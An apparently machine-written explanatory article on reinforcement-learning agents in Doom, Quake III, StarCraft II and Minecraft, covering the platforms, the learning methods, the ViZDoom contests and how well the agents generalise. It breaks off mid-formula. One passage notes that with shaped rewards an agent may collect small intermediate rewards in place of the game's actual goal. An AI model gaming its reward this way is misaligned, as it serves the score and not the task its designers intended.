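# Reinforcement learning agents in Doom, StarCraft II, Minecraft and other 3D games: what they achieved and how far their skills generalise

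## The games, the agents and what generalisation means

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its network so that higher scores become more likely. Video games suit the method because they come with a score, run faster than real time and can restart thousands of times. Since 2016 researchers have used it to build agents (programs that observe a game and choose actions in it) for first-person shooters such as Doom and Quake III, the strategy game StarCraft II and the open-world game Minecraft. Some of these agents have beaten strong human players, but researchers need separate tests to find out whether they can cope with maps, opponents or rules that they did not train on.

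### Four games and their research platforms

To train an agent, researchers need a modified version of the game that passes each observation to a program and carries out the action the program returns. Three such platforms appeared in 2016, according to *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018): ViZDoom for Doom in March, Project Malmo for Minecraft in May, and DeepMind Lab, which uses the Quake III engine, in December. A StarCraft II platform followed in 2017.

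Doom (1993) sends the player through maze-like levels to shoot demons and collect health packs, ammunition and key cards. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still recommends it as a first testing ground because its rules are fairly simple. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) describes a platform that gives the agent the same screen image a player sees, its health and ammunition as numbers and, optionally, the distance to each point in the image. The agent cannot see behind itself or around corners. Its actions correspond to keyboard buttons and mouse movements. Doom normally runs at 35 frames a second, but during learning the engine can wait for the agent to choose an action. Episodes have no standard length because each scenario's designer decides when they end. In the simplest scenario, the agent faces a single monster across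 a room, can step left, step right or shoot, and has 300 frames, or about nine seconds.

Quake III Arena (1999) is a faster shooter in which players fight one another. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) used its engine for a wider set of tasks: mazes, fruit gathering and laser tag against computer-controlled bots. The agent receives first-person pixels, with depth and its own velocity as extras, but no map. It can walk, sidestep, crouch, jump, look around and, in laser tag, fire. An episode in the randomly generated mazes lasts three minutes. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) lists the platform as no longer actively maintained, but *JAXenstein* (2026) reimplements lightweight versions of ViZDoom and DeepMind Lab environments to make experiments faster.

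In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings, raise armies and try to destroy everything the other has built. The agent usually gets no screen pixels. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform that instead supplies map layers, which are grids where each cell holds one fact about a spot, such as the height of the ground or the type of unit standing there. One set of layers covers the area under the camera in detail, and another covers the whole map coarsely. The platform also supplies numbers for resources and the selected units. Later agents, including AlphaStar, also received a list of the visible units with their attributes. In both cases the agent starts with facts that a Doom agent has to work out from an image, so StarCraft II results provide evidence about strategy and control but little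 about vision.

StarCraft II has many more possible actions than a shooter. Vinyals and colleagues defined about 300 kinds of command, most of which need further details such as a point on the screen, and estimated that there are around 100 million possible actions. Their agents acted about 180 times a minute, roughly the pace of an intermediate player. "Fog of war" hides any area where the player has no units, so the agent has to send scouts to learn what the opponent is building. A match lasts from a few minutes to an hour.

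Minecraft has no opponent to beat and no fixed goal. Players dig up and place blocks in a landscape generated from a random seed, and make tools that let them gather rarer materials. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) estimate that a person spends tens of hours on one game. Their platform gives the agent a first-person image and its inventory 20 times a second, and the agent acts through key presses and camera movements. It cannot see anything outside its current view, including ore underground.

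Because Minecraft sets no goal, researchers have to supply one. The best-known task comes from a contest proposed in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019). The agent starts at a random place with nothing and must obtain a diamond. The episode ends when the agent succeeds, dies or reaches 18,000 frames (15 minutes).

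Two Minecraft agents may still face quite different problems. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), a contest entry, notes that MineRL let agents craft an item with a single action, whereas a person has to work through a menu. *GROW* (2026) gives its agent only a 640 by 360 pixel image, without coordinates or internal game data, and *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) makes its agent steer a visible mouse cursor through the menus. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) uses MineRL with an old version of Minecraft (1.16.5) and gives some agents structured data about nearby resources. Scores obtained through such different interfaces are not directly comparable.

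### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation and uses a rule called a policy, here a neural network, to turn it into an action. The game then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. In the one-room Doom scenario, the agent gains 101 points for a kill and loses 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action, so the best policy is to line up quickly and fire once. In StarCraft II, the reward that matters is +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and it arrives only at the end, after thousands of steps. When rewards are this infrequent, researchers often add small intermediate ones, which is called reward shaping. This speeds up learning, but the agent may learn to collect the small rewards instead of pursuing the game's actual goal.

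An agent that cared only about the next reward would never explore a maze. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and one that is 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent gains by reaching rewards sooner. Discounting also makes long games hard. A diamond 18,000 steps away is worth about 10⁻⁷⁹ at γ = 0.99, and only about 0.000000015 at γ = 0.999. Without intermediate rewards or human examples, the agent then has practically no signal to learn from.

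Learning algorithms fall into two families. Value learning estimates how good each action is. In Q-learning, the standard version, the network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. After each step the estimate moves a little towards what the agent has just found out:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

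The new situation is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward for the step is −1, the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 20, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. The target is −1 + 19.8 = 18.8, and the estimate rises from 10 to 10.88. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also has to try others to discover better ones. The Doom agent that Kempka and colleagues trained began by choosing every action at random and ended by choosing one in ten at random.

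Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without using these estimates, by making actions that led to high returns more likely. They work well for continuous actions such as turning a camera, but learning can be slow because returns vary so much between plays of the same game. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by using a second network, the critic, to predict the return. They then adjust the policy, called the actor, according to the difference between the actual and predicted returns. If the agent gets a return of 8, the actions it took become more likely if the critic predicted 5 and less likely if it predicted 12.

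Agents that play from pixels almost always use a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, so it can detect a monster wherever it appears on the screen. The early Doom agent's network was tiny by current standards. It took in a 60-by-45-pixel frame, passed it through two layers of 32 filters each and then a layer of 800 units, and produced eight numbers, one estimated value for each combination of the agent's three buttons.

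A single frame doesn't show the corridor the agent has just left. Feeding in the last few frames together helps, but covers only a moment of play. The usual solution is a recurrent network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a set of numbers from step to step and learns what to store and what to discard.

Agents in these games are also often trained by self-play and behaviour cloning. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Those opponents all come from the same training process, so a person may play in a way that none of them tried. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy recorded human actions, without using reward. The MineRL collection, for instance, holds over 60 million observation-action pairs from more than 500 hours of play. A cloned agent struggles after a mistake that no recorded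 player made, because it has no example to follow. Many projects start with cloning and continue with reinforcement learning.

### Why a high training score proves little

A network that has played one level millions of times may have learned to play the game or merely memorised that level, and its score doesn't show which. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrated this with a deliberately simple program called the Brute, tested on a research platform for old Atari games. Those games start the same way every time and respond identically to identical actions. The Brute records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a well-known deep Q-learning agent. The experimenters then repeated the training with a 25% chance at each step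 that the game would repeat the previous action instead of executing the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308 points, and DQN's to 3,123. Even without this disturbance, the Brute lost to DQN on three of the five games. But on Asterix, the original scores would have misled anyone using them to compare the two programs' skill.

3D platforms can have the same problem. ViZDoom runs deterministically in the modes that suit learning, which is one reason scenario designers place monsters and players at random.

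Random disturbances reveal when an agent is replaying a fixed sequence of actions, but not when it has only learned its way around a single map. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* reports 2018 experiments in which agents trained on one level of a simple two-dimensional Zelda game came close to the maximum score on that level. On other levels of the same game, they often did worse than a policy that pressed buttons at random.

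### The generalisation gap

Researchers can measure generalisation by withholding some levels from training and comparing an agent's scores on the two sets. The generalisation gap is the average score on the training conditions minus the average score on the withheld ones. Consider two hypothetical Doom agents. The first averages 40 kills a match on its training maps and 25 on new maps, so its gap is 15. The second averages 24 and 22, so its gap is 2.

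The second agent generalises better by this measure, but the first still plays better on new maps. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent acting at random has a gap of about zero, because it scores equally badly everywhere. The withheld levels may also be easier, which would shrink the gap even if the agent generalises no better. Kirk and colleagues consider the gap useful when someone needs assurance that performance will not collapse in a new setting, but they recommend the score on the withheld conditions as the main result.

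Agents can need a surprisingly large number of training levels before they play new levels as well as familiar ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a simple platform game with a level generator, and trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels for the same number of steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, meaning that they scored much better on familiar levels than on new ones. The difference was still noticeable at 16,000 levels. Agents that met a fresh level in every episode did best on the test levels. Larger networks and added randomness also improved generalisation. CoinRun is far simpler than any of the four games here, and many of the agents in those games trained on a handful of maps.

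### A ladder of changes

"New conditions" can be as small a change as a monster standing a metre to the left, or as large as a different game. The table lists six kinds of change, roughly from smallest to largest.

| What changes | What stays as in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Map, appearance, opponents, task | The Doom monster starts at another point along the same wall |
| Map | Rules, appearance, task | A Quake III maze with an unfamiliar layout |
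| Appearance | Layout, rules, task | Minecraft with different textures |
| Opponents | Map, rules, task | A StarCraft II agent trained in self-play meets a person |
| Task | Controls and physics | A Minecraft agent that learned to chop wood must find iron |
| Game | At most broad conventions, such as a first-person view | A Doom agent in Quake III |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the categories can overlap. In Minecraft, a new seed produces a whole new landscape, so the first two rows describe the same test. New maps also vary in how much they differ from the training maps. A maze from the same generator as the training mazes is a milder test than one designed by a person.

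Unfamiliar seeds can be an easy test of generalisation. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that, in a simple environment, agents trained on only about ten seeds performed well on 100 new ones. Success on such a test rules out little more than the crudest memorisation.

Changing a game's appearance shows whether an agent relies on colours or textures that have nothing to do with the task. Some DeepMind Lab levels build this check into training by giving the bots random colours in every episode. The MineRL contest's organisers trained each team's learning program from scratch in a version of the game with textures the team had not seen. This tested whether the learning method worked beyond the setting in which its designers had tuned it, but not whether a trained agent could cope with new textures.

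Opponents have their own row because an agent can come to depend on one opponent's habits without anyone noticing. The clearest example is Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, where the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe agents that had learned to infer the ball's height from the enemy paddle. When the researchers made that paddle stop moving while the ball travelled towards the agent, which should make the game no harder, the agents' scores fell. Across 15 Atari games with changes of this sort, mostly simplifications, even the most robust of the standard deep learning agents lost more than half its performance on ten. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15. The Pong agents had learned a real regularity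 rather than a fixed sequence of moves, but it held only while the opponent behaved as before, and testing on any number of new seeds would not have revealed this.

### Zero-shot tests and fine-tuning

Test results also depend on whether the agent may keep learning during the test. In a zero-shot test, the agent faces new conditions without further training. Cobbe and colleagues tested their CoinRun agents this way. An earlier benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games allowed a million steps of practice on the test levels. Continuing to train an already trained network in this way is called fine-tuning.

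A frozen network can still adapt within an episode if it has a memory. In DeepMind Lab's random mazes, a good agent first explores to find the goal, then returns to it by the shortest route as many times as it can in the three-minute episode. It remembers the maze without changing its network's weights, so the test still counts as zero-shot.

A zero-shot test on a new task is fair only if the agent receives its goal as part of the input, for instance as a written instruction, and has trained on enough different goals to make use of it. An agent trained only to chop wood, whose observations contain nothing about its goal, will keep chopping when the experimenter wants iron. Agents that don't meet these conditions have to be fine-tuned on the new task, and the test is then whether earlier training makes the task quicker to learn. Measuring this requires comparing the agent's final score with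 that of a second network trained from scratch on the new task for just as long.

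## Doom contests on known and unseen maps

In 2016 and 2017, ViZDoom's developers held the Visual Doom AI Competition, in which research teams' agents fought one another. One track used a map the teams knew in advance, and the other used maps no team had seen. The contests are early evidence on whether skills learned on some Doom maps work on others, but the tracks also differed in weapons, items and entrants, so their results are hard to compare.

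### Rules and results

Every match was a deathmatch, in which each player fights all the others and re-enters the game after dying. According to *ViZDoom Competitions*, the organisers' account of both events, agents received only the screen image and the figures that a human player sees during matches, such as health and ammunition. This limit did not apply in training, where teams could use depth data, object labels, their own maps and the game's built-in bots, which are scripted opponents with access to the game's internal data. Matches lasted ten minutes and ran in real time, so a slow agent missed frames.

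Agents were scored on frags, meaning kills minus suicides. Suicides were common because a rocket fired at a nearby wall can kill the player who fired it. On the known map, which was fairly cramped, rockets were the only weapon, and an agent could do reasonably well by moving at random and aiming accurately. On the unseen maps, agents started with a pistol and had to find better weapons. The organisers built three unseen maps for 2016. For 2017 they drew five at random from 88 maps in well-regarded community collections.

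| Year | Known map, top four (frags) | Unseen maps, top four (frags) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | F1 559, Arnold 413, Clyde 393, TUHO 312 | IntelAct 256, Arnold 164, TUHO 51, ColbyMules 18 |
| 2017 | Marvin 248, Arnold2 245, Axon 215, TBoy 198 | Arnold4 275, YanShi 273, IntelAct 221, Marvin 193 |

In 2016, F1 won the known-map track and IntelAct won the track on unseen maps. Neither entered the other track, so their wins don't show whether the known map rewarded memorisation. Six agents entered both tracks and finished in nearly the same order in each. Arnold led TUHO both times, and below them two pairs of adjacent agents swapped places. But the gaps between scores changed, with TUHO scoring 76% as many frags as Arnold on the known map and 31% as many on the unseen ones.

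The order changed more in 2017. Marvin fell from first on the known map to fourth on the unseen maps, while YanShi rose from sixth to second. Marvin had survived on the known map by collecting 626 health and armour items, far more than any other agent. The unseen maps had fewer items, and it found only 30 in the same playing time. YanShi's team used code from a different 2016 winner as the base for its agent in each track. The changes in rank therefore reflect the supply of items and the choice of software as well as the agents' ability to handle unfamiliar maps.

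Frags also depend on the opponents, so they can't be compared between years. The organisers entered F1 again in 2017 as a baseline, and its total on the known-map track dropped from 559 to 164. It faced stronger opponents, played one match fewer and, like every other agent, had to wait ten seconds after each death.

### F1: training against gradually stronger opponents

Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, describe how they built F1. Its network takes in the last four frames, together with enlarged copies of their centres to help with aiming, and the agent's health and ammunition. It outputs a probability for each of six actions and, as the critic, a prediction of the return. During training, 255 copies of the game ran at once, so that each update drew on varied experience. The update to the policy's weights w was:

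w ← w + α·(Rₜ − V(sₜ))·∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) + β·∇H(π)

The middle term compares the actual return Rₜ with the critic's prediction V(sₜ), as is usual in actor-critic methods. H is the policy's entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many actions. Wu and Tian found it essential to raise H, which stops the agent from settling on a few actions too early.

Even so, F1 did not learn to play sensibly when trained directly on the contest map against eight built-in bots. Wu and Tian therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. F1 started in a square room with four pillars, where its weakest opponents moved at a fifth of full speed, had 40 health points instead of 100 and carried pistols. Whenever F1 scored more than ten frags, the program chose harder opponents more often. Training then moved to the contest map. Besides +1 for a kill and −1 for a death,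 F1 received shaping rewards, such as 0.15 per unit of ammunition picked up and −0.03 for any action that barely moved it.

In ten-minute matches between versions of the agent, one trained only in the square room averaged 14.5 frags there and 3.6 on the contest map. A version trained on both averaged 8.6 on the contest map, while the built-in bots averaged 0.5. The agent trained only in the room thus beat the bots on a map new to it, but scored less than half as much as the agent that had also trained there. Some of that difference may come from the extra training rather than from knowing the map. The agent trained only in the room tended to stand still and ambush passers-by, while the other kept moving.

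### Arnold: separate networks for exploring and fighting

Arnold was the only agent to finish in the top two in both tracks in both years, with modified versions in 2017. In *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lample and Chaplot (2016) began with a single recurrent Q-network, which fired constantly on the chance that an enemy would walk into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and a large one stopped it from firing at all. They concluded that the network could not reliably detect whether an enemy was in view.

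They solved this by training the network's image layers on two tasks at once. Each frame passes through two convolutional layers, whose output goes to both an LSTM that estimates the value of each action and a small classifier that predicts whether an enemy is visible. During training, the game engine supplies the correct answer for the classifier, and errors in both the action values and the enemy predictions are used to adjust the shared image layers. The engine's answer is unavailable in the contest, but by then the layers have learned to pick out enemies. Detection reached about 90% accuracy within a few hours. After 65 hours of training, the agent's best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4, compared with less than 2 without the enemy-prediction task.

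This recurrent network handles combat. A simpler Q-network handles navigation and can only move the agent forward or turn it left or right. Lample and Chaplot trained the navigation network on maps without enemies, rewarding it for collecting items and covering distance and penalising it for stepping on lava. At each step during play, the combat network chooses the action if it detects an enemy and the agent has ammunition. Otherwise the navigation network chooses. Splitting the tasks made the agent less likely to wait in one place for opponents, as agents with a single network had tended to do.

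### Why Arnold's test does not measure a generalisation gap

Lample and Chaplot trained Arnold on ten maps with randomly changing textures, then tested it against built-in bots for 15 minutes on each of those maps and on each of three new ones.

| Average per map | 10 training maps | 3 test maps |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Kills | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| Deaths | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Suicides | 3.1 | 1.3 |
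| Kill-to-death ratio | 4.58 | 6.94 |

Arnold's kills fell from 66.8 on known maps to 43.0 on unseen ones, a generalisation gap of 23.8, or more than a third. Its kill-to-death ratio rose from 4.58 to 6.94, a gap of −2.36, which would mean that it played better on maps it had never seen. Deaths fell proportionally more than kills, so Arnold was in fewer fights but won a larger share of them. More spacious maps could have that effect even if the agent's skill had not changed.

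Lample and Chaplot give a related reason for the better ratio. The test maps had fewer stairs and changes of level, which are difficult for Arnold because it never learned to look up or down. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects both Arnold's unfamiliarity with the test maps and the difference in difficulty, and the test cannot separate the two effects. An agent trained on the three test maps would have helped to separate them. If it had made 45 kills per map, unfamiliarity would have reduced Arnold's kills per map by only 2, but if it had made 70, the reduction would have been 27.

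Comparing two versions of Arnold on the same maps avoids this problem. On the test maps, adding the navigation network raised kills from 32.0 to 43.0 and the kill-to-death ratio from 3.12 to 6.94. On the training maps, it raised the ratio from 2.83 to 4.58. The network's learned navigation was therefore useful on new maps too, although three maps are a small sample.

### IntelAct: predicting health, ammunition and kills

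IntelAct won the unseen-map track in 2016 with 56% more frags than Arnold. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, call its method Direct Future Prediction. Instead of estimating a single return, the network predicts how ammunition, health and frags will change after each possible action. It makes these predictions for six moments, from about a tenth of a second to 3.7 seconds ahead. The agent then chooses the action

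aₜ = argmaxₐ g · F(oₜ, a, g)

Here oₜ is what the agent observes, F is the list of changes predicted if it takes action a, and g is the goal, a list of weights for how much each change matters. The dot means multiplying each predicted change by its weight and adding up the results.

As a simplified example, suppose the network predicts only one moment ahead and all quantities are on comparable scales. It predicts that shooting will change ammunition by −0.4, health by −0.6 and frags by +0.8, while fetching a health kit will change health by +1 and leave the other two unchanged. With weights of 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for frags, shooting scores −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.3 and fetching the kit scores 0.5, so the agent fetches the kit. If the weights change to 0, 0 and 1, shooting scores 0.8 and fetching the kit scores 0, so the agent shoots.

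Training reduces the squared error between the predictions and what happened. This is supervised learning, though the agent generates all the examples by playing. The agent also gets feedback at every step, rather than only when it kills something. In one test maze, the full method averaged 22.6 frags, compared with 5.0 for a version that predicted only frags, and only at the most distant moment.

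An ordinary Q-network's estimates have the reward's weights built in, so new weights require new training. Direct Future Prediction keeps the quantities separate and applies the weights only when it chooses an action. What happens over the next few seconds also depends on how the agent continues to play, and therefore on its goal, so the network needs the goal as an input. It can only learn how goals affect the future if they vary during training.

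Dosovitskiy and Koltun's results support this. They trained one agent with fixed weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and another with weights drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each episode. When the goal was changed to health alone, the first agent finished with an average of 2.7 health points and the second with 77.8. On the first agent's training goal, the second did almost as well, with 31.5 frags against 33.6. A third agent, trained with weights between −1 and 1, could also follow a pacifist goal that penalised kills. It killed nothing and finished with 83.6 health points. All these tests used the training maze, so only the goal was new.

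A separate experiment varied the maze while keeping the goal fixed. It used a simple maze and a more complex one, each with its original textures and in 100 randomly textured versions. Agents trained on 90 of those versions and were tested on the other ten. The table gives average frags per episode.

| Tested in | Trained in simple maze | Trained in complex maze | Trained in simple maze, 90 versions | Trained in complex maze, 90 versions |
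|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 33.6 | 17.8 | 29.8 | 20.9 |
| Complex maze | 1.6 | 17.1 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Simple maze, new textures | 3.9 | 8.1 | 22.6 | 15.6 |
| Complex maze, new textures | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

The agent trained in the complex maze scored 17.8 in the simple one, just over half the 33.6 scored by an agent trained in the simple maze. Its score in the complex maze was 17.1, so its own two scores did not show this gap. The simple maze is easier, which hid the effect of not having trained in it. Arnold's test did not include a comparison with an agent trained on the test maps.

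The agent trained in the simple maze fell from 33.6 frags to 3.9 when only the textures changed. Training on 90 versions of the maze with different textures greatly reduced this drop, giving 22.6 frags with textures the agent had never seen. It helped less with a new layout. The same agent scored 6.2 in the retextured complex maze, where an agent trained on that layout scored 10.2. For the contest, Dosovitskiy and Koltun used a larger network trained in much the same way on the complex maze with varied textures. Two later Doom benchmarks, MazeExplorer and LevDoom, test generalisation across levels more systematically.

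### Walls, crouching and hand-written rules

Agents in the 2017 contest showed the same weakness on maps designed for human players. The organisers saw certain textures make some agents "fire madly at walls". They also measured detection precision, the share of an agent's attacks made while another player was visible. People score close to 100%. Of the six teams in both tracks, four had lower precision on the unseen maps. Arnold's precision fell from 64% to 55%, and Turmio's from 57% to 37%. Turmio's ranged from 8% on one unseen map to 76% on another, so an average over a few maps can depend heavily on which maps the organisers choose.

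The exceptions were TBoy and YanShi. YanShi's precision rose from 41% to 76%, but the team had changed part of its software between tracks, and the tracks used different weapons.

Agents could struggle as much with unfamiliar opponents as with unfamiliar maps. In 2016 Arnold's creators programmed it to crouch all the time. No agent that year could aim up or down, so many shots missed it. The organisers think the other agents had probably never met a crouching player in training. Arnold died only five times in two hours on the unseen maps and scored 32.8 frags per death, compared with 3.1 for IntelAct, which won the track. The organisers banned crouching in 2017 because the advantage came from a single hard-coded key press. Arnold4 won the unseen-map track that year without crouching, but with only 1.25 frags per death. Smaller maps and stronger opponents would also have lowered its score.

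Crouching was one of many hand-written parts. *ViZDoom Competitions* and the teams' own papers describe the following:

| Agent | What it learned | What its creators wrote by hand |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Movement, aiming and firing | Faster turning and running, and rules for getting unstuck |
| IntelAct | Everything except weapon choice | Weapon choice |
| Arnold (2016) | Navigation and combat | Constant crouching |
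| Arnold2 and Arnold4 (2017) | Movement and combat, in one network | Weapon choice, and running straight ahead after about a second of standing still |
| Marvin | Movement and aiming, starting from recordings of human games | An aiming rule for moments when the network was unsure |
| YanShi | Recognising enemies and items, and choosing actions | Aiming, dodging, scanning the surroundings and escaping from corners |

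Wu and Tian found that F1's rules raised its average on the contest map from 8.7 frags to 10.3. A rule for escaping from corners works about as well on a new map as on an old one, so scores on the unseen-map track partly reflected good programming rather than generalisation by a network.

### Matches against people

Lample and Chaplot also compared Arnold with 20 people on the known contest map. In separate three-minute games against ten built-in bots, Arnold averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths, while the people averaged 12.6 kills and 8.3 deaths. In five-minute matches against each other, Arnold averaged 8.0 kills and the people 5.5. The people died an average of 11.2 times per match, including 3.2 suicides.

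*ViZDoom Competitions* reports, by contrast, that one of the organisers could consistently beat every 2017 agent by a considerable margin, though it took effort and concentration. This is compatible with Arnold's results against 20 people. Lample and Chaplot describe those people as average players, and the matches took place on a small map where Arnold had trained and where careless use of rockets was deadly. The organiser knew the game and had watched the agents closely enough to list their weaknesses, such as circling the same spot while waiting for targets and not chasing enemies that left their view. The comparison with 20 people therefore shows that Arnold beat average players on a familiar map, but not that it played at a strong human level. *Do We Need Transformers to Play FPS Video Games?* (2025) credits Arnold's combination of networks with "optimal results" in deathmatch, which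 is hard to reconcile with the organiser's victories.

### Later deathmatch agents

*Combo-Action* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2019) got much better results on unseen maps by using reinforcement learning for fewer decisions. One network, trained on labelled images, finds enemies, and another estimates distances. A third chooses between moving forward, turning towards open space and spinning round to look for enemies. Hand-written routines turn each choice into a series of key presses, and whenever an enemy appears, another routine aims and fires. The team tested this agent against four earlier contest entrants on ten unfamiliar maps, with ten 10-minute rounds on each. It averaged 27.9 frags a round, against 9.8 for YanShi, 7.0 for Arnold, 4.0 for IntelAct and −0.3 for Marvin. A simplified version came first in the public round of the 2018 contest and second in the private round.

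In matches between eight versions of the agent, the full version averaged 26.4 frags, while one that chose between the three movements at random averaged 17.6. This suggests that the detection network and the routines could produce much of the agent's score without any learned strategy.

*Sample Factory* (2020) describes the opposite approach, with far more training and fewer hand-written parts. The system can simulate over 100,000 frames a second on one computer. Its agents had nearly all of a human player's controls and trained for 2.5 billion frames each. On two maps popular with human players, they beat the hardest built-in bots in every match, by an average of 80.5 kills to 12.6 in deathmatch. The researchers also trained agents by self-play in one-on-one duels. In 100 duels against the best agent trained on built-in bots, the best self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. The bot-trained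 agent had won every match against the bots, but it had overfitted to them. These contests used maps from training, so they show how well the agents coped with a new opponent, not a new map. The researchers judged that even their best agents remained below expert human level, partly because the agents could not hear the game.

In the thesis *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, Huang (2024) trained deathmatch agents on one map and tested them on that map, on the same map with altered textures and on two unseen maps. Some agents received only the screen image, while others also received a label for every pixel, such as wall, enemy or health kit. The agents with labels did significantly better in all the tests. The best agent averaged 19.2 frags on the training map, using labels that a second network produced from the image in real time. Huang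 averaged about 5 when playing with the same buttons.

Huang found that the labelling network was less accurate on an unseen map with structures absent from the training data. The overlap between the areas it marked and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.85 on the training map to 0.68 on the unseen one. Labelling helped the agents on new maps, but they still depended on what the training map looked like, because the labelling network had learned from that map too.

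## Team matches with and against people in Quake III and Dota 2

In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents for team games and matched them with and against people. DeepMind's agents played Capture the Flag in Quake III, and OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, played the strategy game Dota 2. Both beat strong human players, but the matches tested different kinds of generalisation. DeepMind's agents had to cope with new maps as well as new players, while OpenAI Five played on Dota 2's only map, where it had done all its training.

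| Test | Map | Agent's teammates | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III tournament | New | People or other agents | People or other agents |
| Quake III against professional testers | One new map played repeatedly, then a new map every match | A second agent | The same two people, who could practise and confer |
| Dota 2 against the world champions | Training map | Copies of the same network | Five professionals |
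| Dota 2 public arena, competitive games | Training map | Copies of the same network | 3,193 teams |
| Dota 2 in mixed teams | Training map | People and copies | People and copies |

### Capture the Flag on a new map every match

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home. A capture counts only while the team's own flag is at its base, so players have to defend as well as attack. Tagging an opponent with a beam sends that player back to base, and a tagged flag carrier drops the flag. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

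Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues describe DeepMind's agent FTW ("For The Win") in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). *Science* published the work in 2019. FTW receives an 84-by-84-pixel image 15 times a second and chooses among 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. It trained in two-against-two matches.

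The researchers trained some agents indoors and others outdoors. For the indoor agents, a program built a new maze for every match, with the rooms, corridors and bases in different places. It also rotated each maze at random so that agents could not navigate by the sky. Memorising one maze would therefore not help an indoor agent in the next match. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, though, so they were a fairly mild test of how well the agents' skills generalised. The outdoor agents played on about 1,000 hilly landscapes generated in advance, with ten kept back for testing.

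### Thirty agents with their own rewards

In Quake III, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing. The game's own scoring system gives more frequent feedback, such as six points for capturing a flag and one for picking it up, but it was not designed for training agents. An agent that trained against itself using those points as rewards stopped improving before it reached the level of the stronger human players.

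Jaderberg and colleagues instead gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 events, including capturing a flag, tagging an opponent and conceding a capture. They set which events should initially count as good or bad and chose the sizes of the rewards at random. They then adjusted the sizes through population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) that combines ordinary learning with a form of selection:

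1. Thirty agents learn at the same time, each from its own rewards.
2. The program periodically compares two agents' estimated chances of beating each other. A weaker agent receives a copy of the stronger one's network, rewards and learning settings.
3. Most copied rewards and settings stay as they are, but each has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%.
4. The agent plays 1,000 games before it can change in this way again.

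The agents that won matches were copied, so the rewards shifted towards values that helped teams win. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opposing flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

The population also supplied teammates and opponents. For each match, the program picked one agent at random, then three others, favouring those of similar skill. An agent therefore couldn't rely on its partner behaving exactly as it did, as it could in pure self-play. But copying made the agents more alike, and Jaderberg and colleagues list keeping the population varied as an unsolved problem.

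### Two recurrent networks at different speeds

FTW has two recurrent networks, both LSTMs. The fast one updates at every step. The slow one updates only every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly every 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, with population-based training setting the interval. The slow network predicts a set of internal numbers, z, that will guide the agent's actions until its next update. The fast network revises z as new images arrive. Training maximises, in simplified form:

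E[R] − D(Q ‖ P)

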